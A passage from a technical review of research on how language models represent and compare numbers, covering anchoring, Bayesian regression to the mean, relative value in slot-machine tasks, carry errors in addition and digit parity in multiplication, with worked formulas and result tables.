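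They also trained probes to predict the distance between two years from the hidden state at the end of the rating prompt. The ordinary logarithmic distance was readable in early layers, and the distance measured from 2025 became more readable in later ones. Both remained readable in the larger Llama models, while the ordinary distance became much less readable in the last layers of Qwen models. However, the model is already computing its rating at the end of the prompt, and its ratings follow the scale measured from 2025. A probe that predicts distances on that scale may therefore be detecting the upcoming rating rather than a changed representation of each year.

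An absolute scale, with its centre fixed during training, could also explain the ratings. The word "year" might select this scale instead of the ordinary number scale. If recent years appear more often in training text, efficient coding would space them further apart and crowd distant years together. Li and colleagues found similar crowding in three embedding models, and suggest that future years look alike because texts describe few distinct events in them. Researchers could test whether the scale is absolute by telling a model that the current year is 1850. If the scale is relative to the current year given in the prompt, the region where years are easiest to tell apart should move towards 1850.

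### Comparing 2 km with 500 m

Units provide another test, because the numeral alone doesn't give the size of a measurement. To compare 2 km with 500 metres, a model could convert 2 km to 2,000 metres. Or it could compare the numerals and the units separately, then weigh the two differences, since 500 is larger than 2 but a kilometre is larger than a metre.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on lengths and masses. They defined the true margin between two quantities as

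margin = log(r₁) − log(r₂) + log(s₁) − log(s₂),

where r is the numeral and s is the size of the unit. In base-10 logarithms, the margin between 2 km and 500 m is −2.4 for the numerals plus 3 for the units, or 0.6, so 2 km is about four times as long. Accuracy was high for large margins and fell sharply as the margin approached zero.

The researchers then fitted simple statistical models to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one quantity over the other. The table gives the R² of these predictions for metric lengths, for all pairs and for close pairs, in which the longer length was at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

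| Information used for the prediction | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a shared scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Sizes of the numeral and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Directions of the numeral and unit differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |

When two lengths are close, the model's preference depends mostly on which has the larger numeral and which has the larger unit. If the units differ, the length with the larger unit must have the smaller numeral, so these two cues always favour opposite sides. Exact conversion to metres would not produce this dependence on numeral and unit. Noisy conversion combined with a bias towards certain units might, since even a small bias would matter when the true lengths are almost equal.

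The researchers also used distributed alignment search to find parts of the hidden state that control the answer. They took the numeral difference from one comparison and the unit difference from another, inserted both into a third, and checked whether the answer matched their sum. These changes worked best at the last token of the second unit, where at every layer reported they controlled the answer better than changes to the two quantities on a shared scale. Changes on the shared scale still did better than chance, so some information about true size was present.

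The evidence that the model uses a crude shortcut comes from its errors on close pairs, where the directions of the numeral and unit differences predict its preference much better than their sizes do. The intervention alone does not show this, because adding the exact numeral difference to the exact unit difference gives the true margin, just as subtracting the two converted lengths does. A model could therefore compare 2 km with 500 m correctly without representing 2,000 metres.

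Sasaki and colleagues compared these alternatives after the model had read both quantities, so a separate representation of 2 km as a length could still exist at the tokens for "2 km". But their results and Cacioli's finding that expressions with the same unit tend to cluster give little evidence that models routinely convert quantities to one absolute scale.

### Holding the number fixed and changing the range

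To test whether a model rescales a number to its context, researchers need to keep the number the same and change only the other values. For example, they could show a model a list of numbers from 0 to 100 or from 40 to 60, followed in both cases by the same sentence containing 60. The list has to come first to affect the hidden state at the 60 in that sentence.

They could then apply a linear probe trained on the wide range to the narrow range without any refitting. If the representation is fully relative, the decoded value will be

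50 + 5 × (n − 50),

so 55 becomes 75 and 60 becomes 100. Plotting decoded values against true ones gives a slope of 1 for an absolute scale and 5 for a relative one, with slopes in between for a mixture. The slope matters more than the average error, since the new context might add a constant to every prediction without changing the scale. Unlike Procrustes analysis, this test keeps the rule fixed and lets the stretch show up in the results.

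Researchers could then check whether the model uses the rescaled value. In the wide context, they could ask the model which is larger, 60 or 70, and replace only the size component of 60 with the one from the narrow context. If that component encodes size relative to the context, it corresponds to 100 in the wide context and the model should choose 60, whereas if it encodes absolute size, the model should still choose 70. Copying the whole hidden state would be less informative, because that would also copy the digits of 60.

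No published study appears to have run this test. The nearest is *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), which measured how models represent rewards from imaginary slot machines. The machines came in pairs with average payouts of, for example, $15 and $18 or $21 and $24. The $18 machine was the better of its pair, but it paid less than the $21 machine, which was the worse of another pair. A choice between these two therefore tests whether a model relies more on relative or absolute value.

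Hayes and colleagues examined the 3,072 activations in the last layer of Google's Gemma-7B at the end of each prompt, just before the model chose a machine. They tested whether each activation varied with the difference in absolute value, the difference in relative value, or both. When earlier text only listed the payouts, 19% of activations varied with absolute value and 3% with relative value. When the text also compared the payouts in each pair, these figures were 2% and 72%.

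The wording of a prompt can therefore change which kind of value is prominent when a model makes a choice. But the model could learn which machine had done better from the verbal comparisons, without rescaling any dollar amount. The last layer also reflects the choice itself, and when the prompt included comparisons, the model chose the machine with the higher relative value 91% of the time. The hidden states at the payouts would be a better place to look for rescaling.

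In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced how an irrelevant number in the prompt affects multiple-choice answers in Qwen and Llama models with seven to eight billion parameters. Within each model, the connections that carried the effect of a low number also largely accounted for the effect of a high one. They tracked the score of the correct option relative to that of the option matching the irrelevant number. The irrelevant number could change this relative score by altering how the model represents the other quantities, or by making the matching option more likely without altering those representations. Probing or patching the representations of the other quantities could distinguish these two explanations.

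## Do a model's estimates shift with the range of the numbers in its prompt?

An easier way to look for rescaling is to study a model's answers. Researchers ask a model to estimate the same quantity after small values, large values or a single irrelevant number, and the estimates often move towards the earlier numbers. The model may represent the quantity relative to those numbers, but a model with an absolute scale can produce the same shift if its reading of the prompt is uncertain.

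### The Bayesian observer

Suppose someone is estimating the lengths of a series of lines, most of them near 40 cm. One line looks about 60 cm long, but the reading is noisy. Long lines are rare in this series, so the reading is more likely to be too high than too low, and the best guess is slightly below 60. An observer who makes this correction reports

estimate = (1 − w)·x + w·m,

where x is the observed value, m is the centre of recent values and w is the weight on that centre. With w = 0.2, a true 60 becomes 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 when the values centre on 40, and 64 when they centre on 80. This shift is known as regression to the mean. Within each series, small values come out too large and large values too small, so a plot of estimates against true values has a slope of 0.8 instead of 1.

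The observer is Bayesian because it combines a noisy measurement with a prior, which is an expectation based on earlier values. If the noise and the recent values both follow bell curves, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

w = σ²/(σ² + s²),

where σ is the spread of the noise and s is the spread of the recent values. A weight of 0.2 is therefore right when the values vary twice as much as the noise, for example with σ = 10 and s = 20. The typical error then falls from 10 to about 8.9, so accepting some bias makes the estimates more accurate overall. An observer who reads each line precisely should put almost no weight on the centre.

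In a sequential version, the observer updates its expectation after every trial:

new estimate = previous estimate + K·(x − previous estimate).

With K = 0.8, this observer estimates 60 as 56 if its previous estimate was 40, and as 64 if its previous estimate was 80. Recent trials affect its estimates most, so changing the order of the trials changes the estimates.

### Absolute and relative scales can give the same answers

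The Bayesian observer can hold 60 on an absolute scale and let the context affect only its answer. But the same formula can also be written as

estimate = m + (1 − w)·(x − m),

which describes a model that holds only the distance from the centre, shrinks that distance by 20% and adds the centre back. Both models report 56 and 64, so regression to the mean can't show which scale a model uses.

A relative scale can also push answers in the opposite direction. Suppose a model represents a number n as z = (n − m)/s and always converts z back with the fixed rule 60 + 20z. If s is 20, then 60 becomes +1 in the series centred on 40 and −1 in the series centred on 80, so the model reports 80 in the first series and 40 in the second. Psychologists call a shift away from the context "contrast" and a shift towards it "assimilation". The Bayesian observer produces only assimilation, so contrast is better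 evidence than assimilation that something in the model is relative.

Changing the width of the range could also separate the two scales. On an absolute scale, the noise stays the same when the range widens, so the observer should rely less on the centre. On a relative scale with a fixed amount of noise in z, the noise in the original units grows with the range, and the best weight does not change. If the values centre on 40, the two scales give these estimates for a true 60:

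| Spread of recent values | Absolute scale, noise of 10 | Relative scale, noise of half the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 56 |
| 20 | 56 | 56 |
| 40 | 58.8 | 56 |

This test works only if the noise arises in the representation. If the noise comes from a blurred picture, it is present before any rescaling, so both scales predict the results in the middle column.

### Estimating lines, paths and conversations

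Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, looked for regression to the mean in nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick. The four tasks in their benchmark, BayesBench, are to estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. In the first three tasks, the model receives text, an image or both. The text version of a line is a row of characters, so the model has to work out the quantity instead of reading it from a numeral.

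Each task has three sessions, one with short values, one with medium values and one with long values. The ranges overlap, so the same value can be near the top of one session and near the bottom of another. Every prompt includes earlier trials and the model's answers to them. The researchers asked for a number without any reasoning, but they could only reduce GPT-5 Mini's reasoning, not switch it off.

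The researchers fitted three kinds of observer to the answers: a straight line, the static Bayesian observer and the sequential one. None fitted best in every case. In one experiment on line ratios, Llama-4 Maverick's estimates moved towards the middle of each session's range, and the static observer described them best. The sequential observer best described GPT-5 Mini's answers in an experiment where the prompt told the model to behave like a Bayesian observer. Evidence for Bayesian behaviour was stronger with images than with text.

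A good fit is weak evidence, though, because within one session the static Bayesian observer's estimates form a straight line with a slope of 1 − w. A model that drifted towards a particular number for any other reason would produce the same pattern. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that regression alone is not enough, and they also tested whether w rises when it should by making five changes: telling the model to act as a Bayesian observer, stating the range of recent values, blurring the images by a constant amount, blurring them progressively, and including a longer history of trials.

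For each change, a model gains a point if w rises or stays the same and loses a point if w falls. If w is above 0.9 after the change, the model scores zero, because its estimates then barely depend on the input. The total over three tasks can range from −15 to 15.

| Model | Line ratio | Marker position | Path distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
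| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If each change moved w up or down at random, the total would have a standard deviation of at most 3.9. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the top two totals but could easily explain the bottom four. The score is also generous, since a model gets a point even when w does not move. Two of the five changes involve telling the model that its data are noisy, so some of the adjustment may come from following instructions.

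More accurate models generally behaved in a more Bayesian way, but there were exceptions. On the path task, GPT-5 Mini's error with text alone was about 1% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range, and its error with an image alone was about 20%. If the two errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two estimates gives the image a weight of about 0.25%. The image still affected GPT-5 Mini's combined estimates more than it should have. Llama-4 Maverick was less accurate overall, but its estimates from text and images together were more accurate than the best weighted average of its separate estimates.

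When the prompt gave the range of the last ten values, the models showed much less sign of updating from trial to trial. When the researchers deliberately gave a misleading range, errors generally grew, which they interpret as estimates moving towards the stated values. This is assimilation, so either scale could produce it. The blurred images do not distinguish between the scales either, because blur adds noise before the model represents the quantity. Researchers could distinguish between them by comparing the fitted w for narrow and wide ranges with the same centre.

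### Slot machines learned in pairs

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) reports a bias in choices between slot machines that assimilation cannot explain. The experiment used the pairs described earlier, made up of eight machines whose average payouts rose from $15 to $36 in steps of $3. Individual payouts varied by about $1. A model chose between the machines in each pair five times, and each prompt listed what both machines had paid in all earlier rounds. The model then chose a machine from each of the 28 possible pairs, with the full record still in the prompt.

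By the last round of learning, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better machine in the original pairs about 99% of the time and Llama-2-70B about 82%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-13B learned less well, so the researchers left them out of the second part. The table shows how often the other two models chose the higher-paying machine when the $18 machine, the better machine in its original pair, was paired with the worse machine from another pair.

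| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, $21 or $18 | GPT-4 Turbo, $33 or $18 | Llama-2-70B, $21 or $18 | Llama-2-70B, $33 or $18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts listed by round | 17% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Differences within each round stated | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| Each payout on its own line | 87% | 100% | 50% | 87% |
| Model first estimates expected payouts | 97% | 100% | 80% | 97% |

With the ordinary record, GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the $18 machine over the $21 one. A Bayesian observer would not do this. If it moved each payout 20% of the way towards the centre of its pair, $18 would become $17.70 and $21 would become $21.30, which widens the gap and makes the correct choice easier. The bias is a contrast effect, in which $18 seems larger because it appeared beside $15, and $21 seems smaller because it appeared beside $24.

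However, as with Gemma-7B earlier, GPT-4 Turbo may simply be using how often each machine beat its partner, which the $18 machine did in nearly every round. GPT-4 Turbo's bias almost disappeared when each payout was on its own line, which kept the amounts and their order but made the pairs less obvious. Both models also chose well after estimating the expected payouts, so they could still recover the absolute amounts from the prompt.

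In a larger study, Hayes and colleagues ran five slot-machine tasks on four models, including newer versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Stating the differences in each round raised accuracy on the original groups of machines from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it on new combinations from 77.1% to 73.4%. The researchers measured the bias by how often the models chose the machine with the better record in its original group. In the task with payouts from $15 to $36, a player who always maximised payoffs would choose that machine 62.5% of the time. The models chose it 72.1% of the time without the differences stated and 92.6% of the time with them. They chose it more often than a payoff-maximising player would in two of the five tasks without the differences stated and in four with them.

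The researchers then described the choices with a formula for the value of each payout:

value = (1 − ω)·A + ω·R.

Here A is the payout's position in the range of all payouts so far, R is its position in the range of the current round, and ω is the weight on R. The fitted ω averaged 0.13 with the ordinary record and 0.26 when the differences were stated. But when a round has only two machines, R is always 1 for the higher payout and 0 for the lower one, so the formula adds the same bonus to the higher payout however large the gap is.

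Payouts in this task ranged from about $12 to $39, so the average weights make a win worth about $4 with the ordinary record and $10 with the differences stated. These values roughly match GPT-4 Turbo's choices in the first study. With the ordinary record, it usually chose wrongly when the gap was $3 but not when it was $9 or $15. With the differences stated, it also chose wrongly when the gap was $9.

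Another of the five tasks gives more direct evidence of a bonus for winning. One machine paid $27 in 80% of rounds and $12 in the rest, an average of $24, while the machine paired with it always paid $26. Hayes and colleagues report that the models, like people, tended to favour machines that won most rounds, even when they paid less on average.

The formula also cannot show whether the dollar amounts are absolute in the sense used here. Its "absolute" term, A, depends on the range of all payouts, but changing that range affects every machine equally, so their order stays the same.

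A bonus for winning is also hard to tell apart from rescaled payouts in people. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, explain similar human choices without rescaling. They suggest that people add an all-or-nothing signal to a payout's absolute value when they have picked the best available option. Hayes and colleagues reject this explanation for language models because they say the models have no intrinsic goals. But a model does not need goals to register which of two payouts was higher.

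Groups of three machines could distinguish rescaling from an all-or-nothing signal. If the machines pay $14, $32 and $50, rescaling gives the middle one a value of 0.5, while an all-or-nothing signal gives it 0. One of the five tasks included such groups, but in that task an ideal player would already choose the machine with the better record 96.9% of the time, which leaves almost no room to detect a bias.

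These results also come from models released in 2023 and early 2024. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) again reports signs of relative encoding across several tasks and models, but no other team appears to have published a replication with newer models.

### Irrelevant numbers

Anchoring is the shift of an estimate toward an irrelevant number. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65 before estimating the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

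Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, gave similar questions to six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Each estimate was the average of all answers from 0% to 100%, weighted by the probability the model gave them. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the models was 7.17 percentage points. Most shifts went towards the anchor, but their size varied widely, and Llama-2-7B's estimates sometimes moved away from it.

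A shift of 7.17 points is 13% of the distance between the anchors. The Bayesian observer would produce this shift if it gave the anchor a weight of 0.13, but so would a model that repeated the anchor 13% of the time and otherwise ignored it. The full distribution of answers could distinguish these explanations, because copying would add a second peak at the anchor, while averaging would move the main peak.

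Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. Each prompt had four parts, including the anchor, and the study scored the answers with every combination of parts present or absent. The anchor's contribution to an answer is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor is added. This contribution often did not match the shift in the estimate. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, a high anchor usually raised the estimate but contributed less on average than a low anchor.

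The mismatch is weak evidence about how anchoring works, because the study averaged the contribution over all 101 answers. If an anchor made every answer twice as likely, the average contribution would rise, but the estimate would stay the same. An estimate moves only when some answers gain more than others, and the average doesn't show those differences.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models on 50 factual questions. The anchors were 1.5 times the true answer and the true answer divided by 1.5, and the prompt described them as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. Jhang's index compares the gap between a model's two estimates with the gap between the two anchors:

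index = [ln(high estimate) − ln(low estimate)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For a Bayesian observer that averages logarithms, the index equals the weight on the anchor. Qwen3-8B had an average index of 0.95, which would correspond to estimates of about 147 and 68 if the true answer were 100. The average was only 0.04 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

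Such differences could reflect how precisely the models have learned the answers. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol had often already learned them, and an observer with a precise measurement should ignore an irrelevant number. Confidence may matter more than accuracy. In earlier work that Owusu and colleagues summarise, models that were confident but wrong could resist an anchor, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. This fits the Bayesian observer, whose weight on the anchor depends on how precise it takes its own measurement to be, and explaining it does not require a relative scale.

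The anchoring effect also varies with the form of the answer requested. When Jhang asked for five estimates with weights instead of a single number, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while that of gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.04 to 0.20. The request comes at the end of the prompt, so it cannot change the hidden states at the anchor. At least part of the anchoring effect must therefore depend on how the model produces its answer.

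### Pathways that carry the anchor

To trace the connections that carry anchoring, Owusu and colleagues used 100 estimation questions with nine possible answers each. One version of the prompt mentioned a number from a slot machine before the question, and a control version replaced the number with a string of Xs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a low anchor lowered the average answer by 14% of the range of options and a high anchor raised it by 20%. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were only about 4%.

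To find the connections that contributed to the anchor's effect, the researchers kept a selected set at their values from the control prompt and gave all the others their values from the anchored prompt. They measured how much of the anchor's effect on the answer scores disappeared. About two thirds of the most important 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors. The important connections began mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen and in earlier layers in Llama.

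The same connections were less reliable after instruction tuning. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the top 5% of its own connections removed 92% of the effect, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version removed only 29%.

When the researchers reduced the number of options to two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers moved away from the anchor, which a tendency to copy the anchor cannot explain. A high anchor lowered the average answer by 42% of the range, and a low anchor raised it by about 11%.

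A relative scale with a fixed readout predicts a shift in this direction. But the same model's answers moved towards the anchor when it had nine options. The options come after the anchor in the prompt, so they cannot have changed how the model represented the anchor. The reversal probably comes from how the model chooses between the options. For example, it may avoid an option that matches a number it has identified as irrelevant.

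## What do arithmetic errors reveal about the representation?

An exact calculation has one right answer, so its errors are easier to interpret than shifts in an estimate. Each kind of representation should also produce different errors. The table shows likely wrong answers when the right answer is 833.

| Source of the error | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Noise on a compressed scale | 829, 832, 836 |
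| Noise on a cycle of 100, with shorter cycles intact | 823, 843 |
| Noise on the tens digit's cycle of 5, with its parity intact | 813, 853 |
| A missed or extra carry into one digit | 823, 843, 733 |

On a compressed scale with constant noise, errors grow in proportion to the number, and wrong answers should cluster around the right one with no pattern in their final digits.

A periodic representation can lose one cycle and keep the others. If noise blurs only the cycle of 100, the final digit stays right and the answer is wrong by a multiple of 10. If the model loses a digit's remainder after division by 5 but keeps its parity (whether it is odd or even), an error turns a correct 3 into 1, 5, 7 or 9. A model that works digit by digit can also miss a carry or add one that isn't there, which makes a digit wrong by one.

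Some of these predictions overlap. A model that answers 823 when the correct sum is 833 could have a blurred cycle of 100 or could have missed a carry. Telling these apart requires looking at which problems the model gets wrong as well as what it answers.

### Errors of exactly 10 or 100

Levy and Geva tested Llama-3-8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals of up to three digits. Most wrong answers differed from the correct answer by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected only one digit, which was often not the units digit. GPT-4o made similar errors when it added 20 numbers.

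Noise on a single size scale would not produce this pattern, because it would make 832 and 834 the most common wrong answers. Llama also writes any answer up to 999 as one token, so the errors must come from how it computed or represented the total, not from writing one digit wrong. The errors don't show whether Llama has a separate circle for each digit or longer cycles for the whole number, since noise on a cycle of 100 also causes errors of 10.

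Levy and Geva also asked the model to compare numbers that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model represented numbers on any smooth scale of size, the pairs that differ in the hundreds should be the easiest. Occasional errors unrelated to the numbers could explain part of this pattern, but not why the model did worst on the largest differences.

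Levy and Geva suggest that representing digits separately helps because a small error on a digit's circle does not reach the next digit, so a model can recover the exact digit after each noisy step.

### Carries in long sums

A model that writes a sum from left to right has to anticipate carries from columns it has not yet written. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B does this, using 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. Qwen writes one digit per token. The researchers stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so an earlier mistake could not cause a later one.

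They describe the pressure to carry into a column by its carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the hundreds digit of the total, 651, is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

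Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some noise and then rounds the estimate down to a whole number, a process they call noisy quantisation. If the noise follows a bell curve with spread σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(x) is the share of a standard bell curve above x. The first term covers estimates that fall below the true carry, and the second covers estimates that reach the next whole number.

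In the best fit to Qwen's errors, the noise had a standard deviation (σ) of about 0.05. Suppose the model is adding 123, 341 and 233. The last two digits add up to 97, so the carry potential at the hundreds is 0.97 and the true carry is 0. If the model's estimate is just 0.03 too high, it will carry a 1 and write 7 instead of 6 in the hundreds place. That error is 0.6σ, so the chance of this mistake is Q(0.6), or about 27%. At a potential of 1.50, both boundaries are 10σ away, and the model should almost never make this mistake.

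Qwen's error rate did peak where the potential was near a whole number, and it was lowest where the potential was about halfway between two whole numbers. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the off-by-one error rate. At the fifth digit of the answer, which the researchers studied most closely, 93% of errors were off by one. The first and last digits followed different patterns.

Similar peaks appeared in Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B, with an R² of about 0.7 and noise of 0.05 and 0.07, respectively. In Qwen3-4B, the noise rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. At a noise of 0.25, even a potential of 1.50 has an error rate of about 5%.

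The carry potential measures size relative to a column's place value. If the noise is 0.05 in every column, as the pooled fit assumes, it corresponds to an error of 5 in the digits below the hundreds and 50,000 in the digits below the millions. Errors therefore grow with place value, much as they would on a compressed scale. Within one column, however, the fit assumes the same noise at 0.97 and 1.97, so this part of the scale is linear.

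A model could also make errors near whole numbers if it looks only one column ahead and guesses whenever that column leaves the carry uncertain. Earlier work by Baeumel and others attributes carry errors in smaller models to this limited lookahead. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by comparing error rates at potentials of 0.91 and 0.99 in sums where the next column adds up to 9. If noise of 0.05 causes the errors, their rates should be about 4% and 42%, whereas a model that looks only one column ahead should do equally badly on both.

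### Correcting carries with probes

If Qwen still represents the correct column sum and carry potential when it writes a wrong digit, probes should be able to fix the answer. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the final digit of the column sum and another the carry potential. They kept the model's digit if it matched the column sum plus any carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential. Otherwise they replaced it with the digit implied by the two probes.

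This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. With no tolerance around the estimated potential, only 23.2% of answers were completely correct. The probes then overrode too many correct digits near whole-number boundaries, as expected if the potential itself is noisy.

In a version without the tolerance, replacing the carry probe's estimate with the true carry raised digit accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while replacing the column sum estimate with the true sum raised it only to 90.5%. The carry is therefore less reliable than the column sum, at least as the probes estimate them.

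It is less certain that the model already had the correct answer, because each probe was a small neural network with two hidden layers and could have done some of the calculation itself. A similar probe trained to predict the correct digit directly reached 89.1%, almost as high as the two-probe method, and slightly outperformed it in Qwen3-8B.

Wen and colleagues also shifted hidden states between the groups for a carry of 1 and a carry of 2. In one example, this changed the model's output digit from 4 to 5, and hidden states near the boundary needed smaller shifts. But the researchers made these shifts in the last layer, where the same direction also separates the output 4 from the output 5. The result shows that the states are ordered between the two answers, but not that an earlier layer uses this direction to compute the carry.

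### Parity in multiplication

Multiplication also requires carries, but they are harder to anticipate because each column combines several products. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested whether the addition model also applies to multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, ranging from products of one-digit numbers to a three-digit number times a four-digit one, and asked for the answer without intermediate steps.

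The prediction that errors cluster where the carry potential is near a whole number failed clearly in Qwen3.5-2B. On products of two-digit numbers, the best-fitting curve had an R² of −1.74, so always predicting the average error rate would have been more accurate. Accuracy did fall as the number of carries increased.

The potential stays below 3 when adding three numbers but can reach 17 when multiplying two-digit ones. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains two products of 81 plus a carry of 8 from the units, which total 170 and give a potential of 17. Bolton and colleagues fitted the same amount of noise at every potential. If the noise were instead 5% of the potential, its spread would be 0.85 at 17, enough to blur the peaks between neighbouring whole numbers. Their result therefore rules out constant noise more clearly than it rules out noisy carries in general. The model may also not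 multiply by columns at all.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits usually had the same parity as the correct ones. This was true of 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong tens digits. A wrong digit chosen at random would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the correct parity. A baseline calculated from how often the model writes each digit was about the same for the tens. In the units column, 89.8% of wrong digits had the correct parity, but the baseline there was 79.1% because most products are even.

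A cycle of length 2 for the whole number can't explain the result for the tens digit. For example, 1,652 and 1,662 are both even, but the tens digit is odd in the first and even in the second. The model would need a cycle of length 20 for the whole number or a separate representation of each digit. Qwen writes one digit per token, so a separate representation seems plausible, but Bolton and colleagues did not examine the model's hidden states.

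Parity may also be easier to compute than the digit itself. When both numbers are even, as in 46 × 38, the parity of the product's tens digit depends only on the two units digits. Here 6 × 8 is 48, which has an even tens digit, and so does the full product, 1,748. The model could therefore get the parity right without computing the digit, or it could compute the digit correctly and then lose part of it to noise. Comparing problems where parity is easy to compute with problems where it is hard would help separate these explanations.

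Errors in the higher place-value columns were more like those in addition. Of the wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, although these columns had few errors. An off-by-one error changes the digit's parity, so different processes seem to cause errors at opposite ends of the number.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the correct product by 1.1% on average. This does not establish a compressed scale, because although it is consistent with a model that represents the product's rough size, it would also be expected if most mistakes were in low-order digits. For example, answering 1,652 instead of 1,692 for 47 × 36 gets the tens digit wrong but is an error of only 2.4%. Noise on a compressed scale would also not preserve the parity of individual digits.

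The parity effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma were at chance. Single-digit tokens are not enough to produce the effect, because Gemma also uses them, and putting spaces between Llama's digits did not produce it. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers, it was right only 26.5% of the time, but 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity. This counts against Bolton and colleagues' suggestion that Llama and Gemma may be too inaccurate to show the effect. The effect seems to reflect something particular to the Qwen models, even though many model families have periodic representations.

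Some wrong digits may reflect the training text more than how a model represents numbers. *Benford's Curse* (2025) tested Mistral-7B on problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The first wrong digit in the model's answers was disproportionately often a small one, and the distribution of these digits closely followed Benford's law. When a model has no strong prediction for a digit, it may therefore output one that is common in its training text. This bias could contribute to errors in any calculation, but it does not explain why Qwen's addition errors peak near carry boundaries or why its wrong tens digits have the same parity as the correct ones.

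### Wave patterns in right and wrong answers

Wave probes can test whether a model's periodic representation of the correct result is less clear when the model answers wrongly. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* describes probes trained to predict the correct result of a calculation before the model wrote its answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, these probes were more accurate when the model went on to answer correctly.

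In late layers, some link between probe errors and the model's arithmetic errors is almost unavoidable, because the hidden state there determines the answer. If the model is about to write 652 instead of 692, its hidden state should resemble the pattern for 652, and a probe for 692 should do worse. Lower probe accuracy may therefore reflect a clear representation of the wrong number rather than a blurred representation of the right one.

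The probes could sometimes read the correct result even when the model gave a wrong answer. This happened for 56.8% of errors in subtraction, 26.3% in multiplication and 94.4% in division, where the model got only 5.9% of answers right. The researchers counted a success if a probe worked at any layer, which gave the probes many chances to find the right number. The high figure for division therefore does not mean the model had nearly always finished the calculation correctly.

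They then intervened on wrong answers in three models. For each number from 0 to 999, they constructed a vector e that the probe would read as that number. They mixed the vector for the correct answer into the model's hidden state h:

h′ = αh + (1 − α)e,

where α sets how much of the original state remains. At some layers, this corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division.

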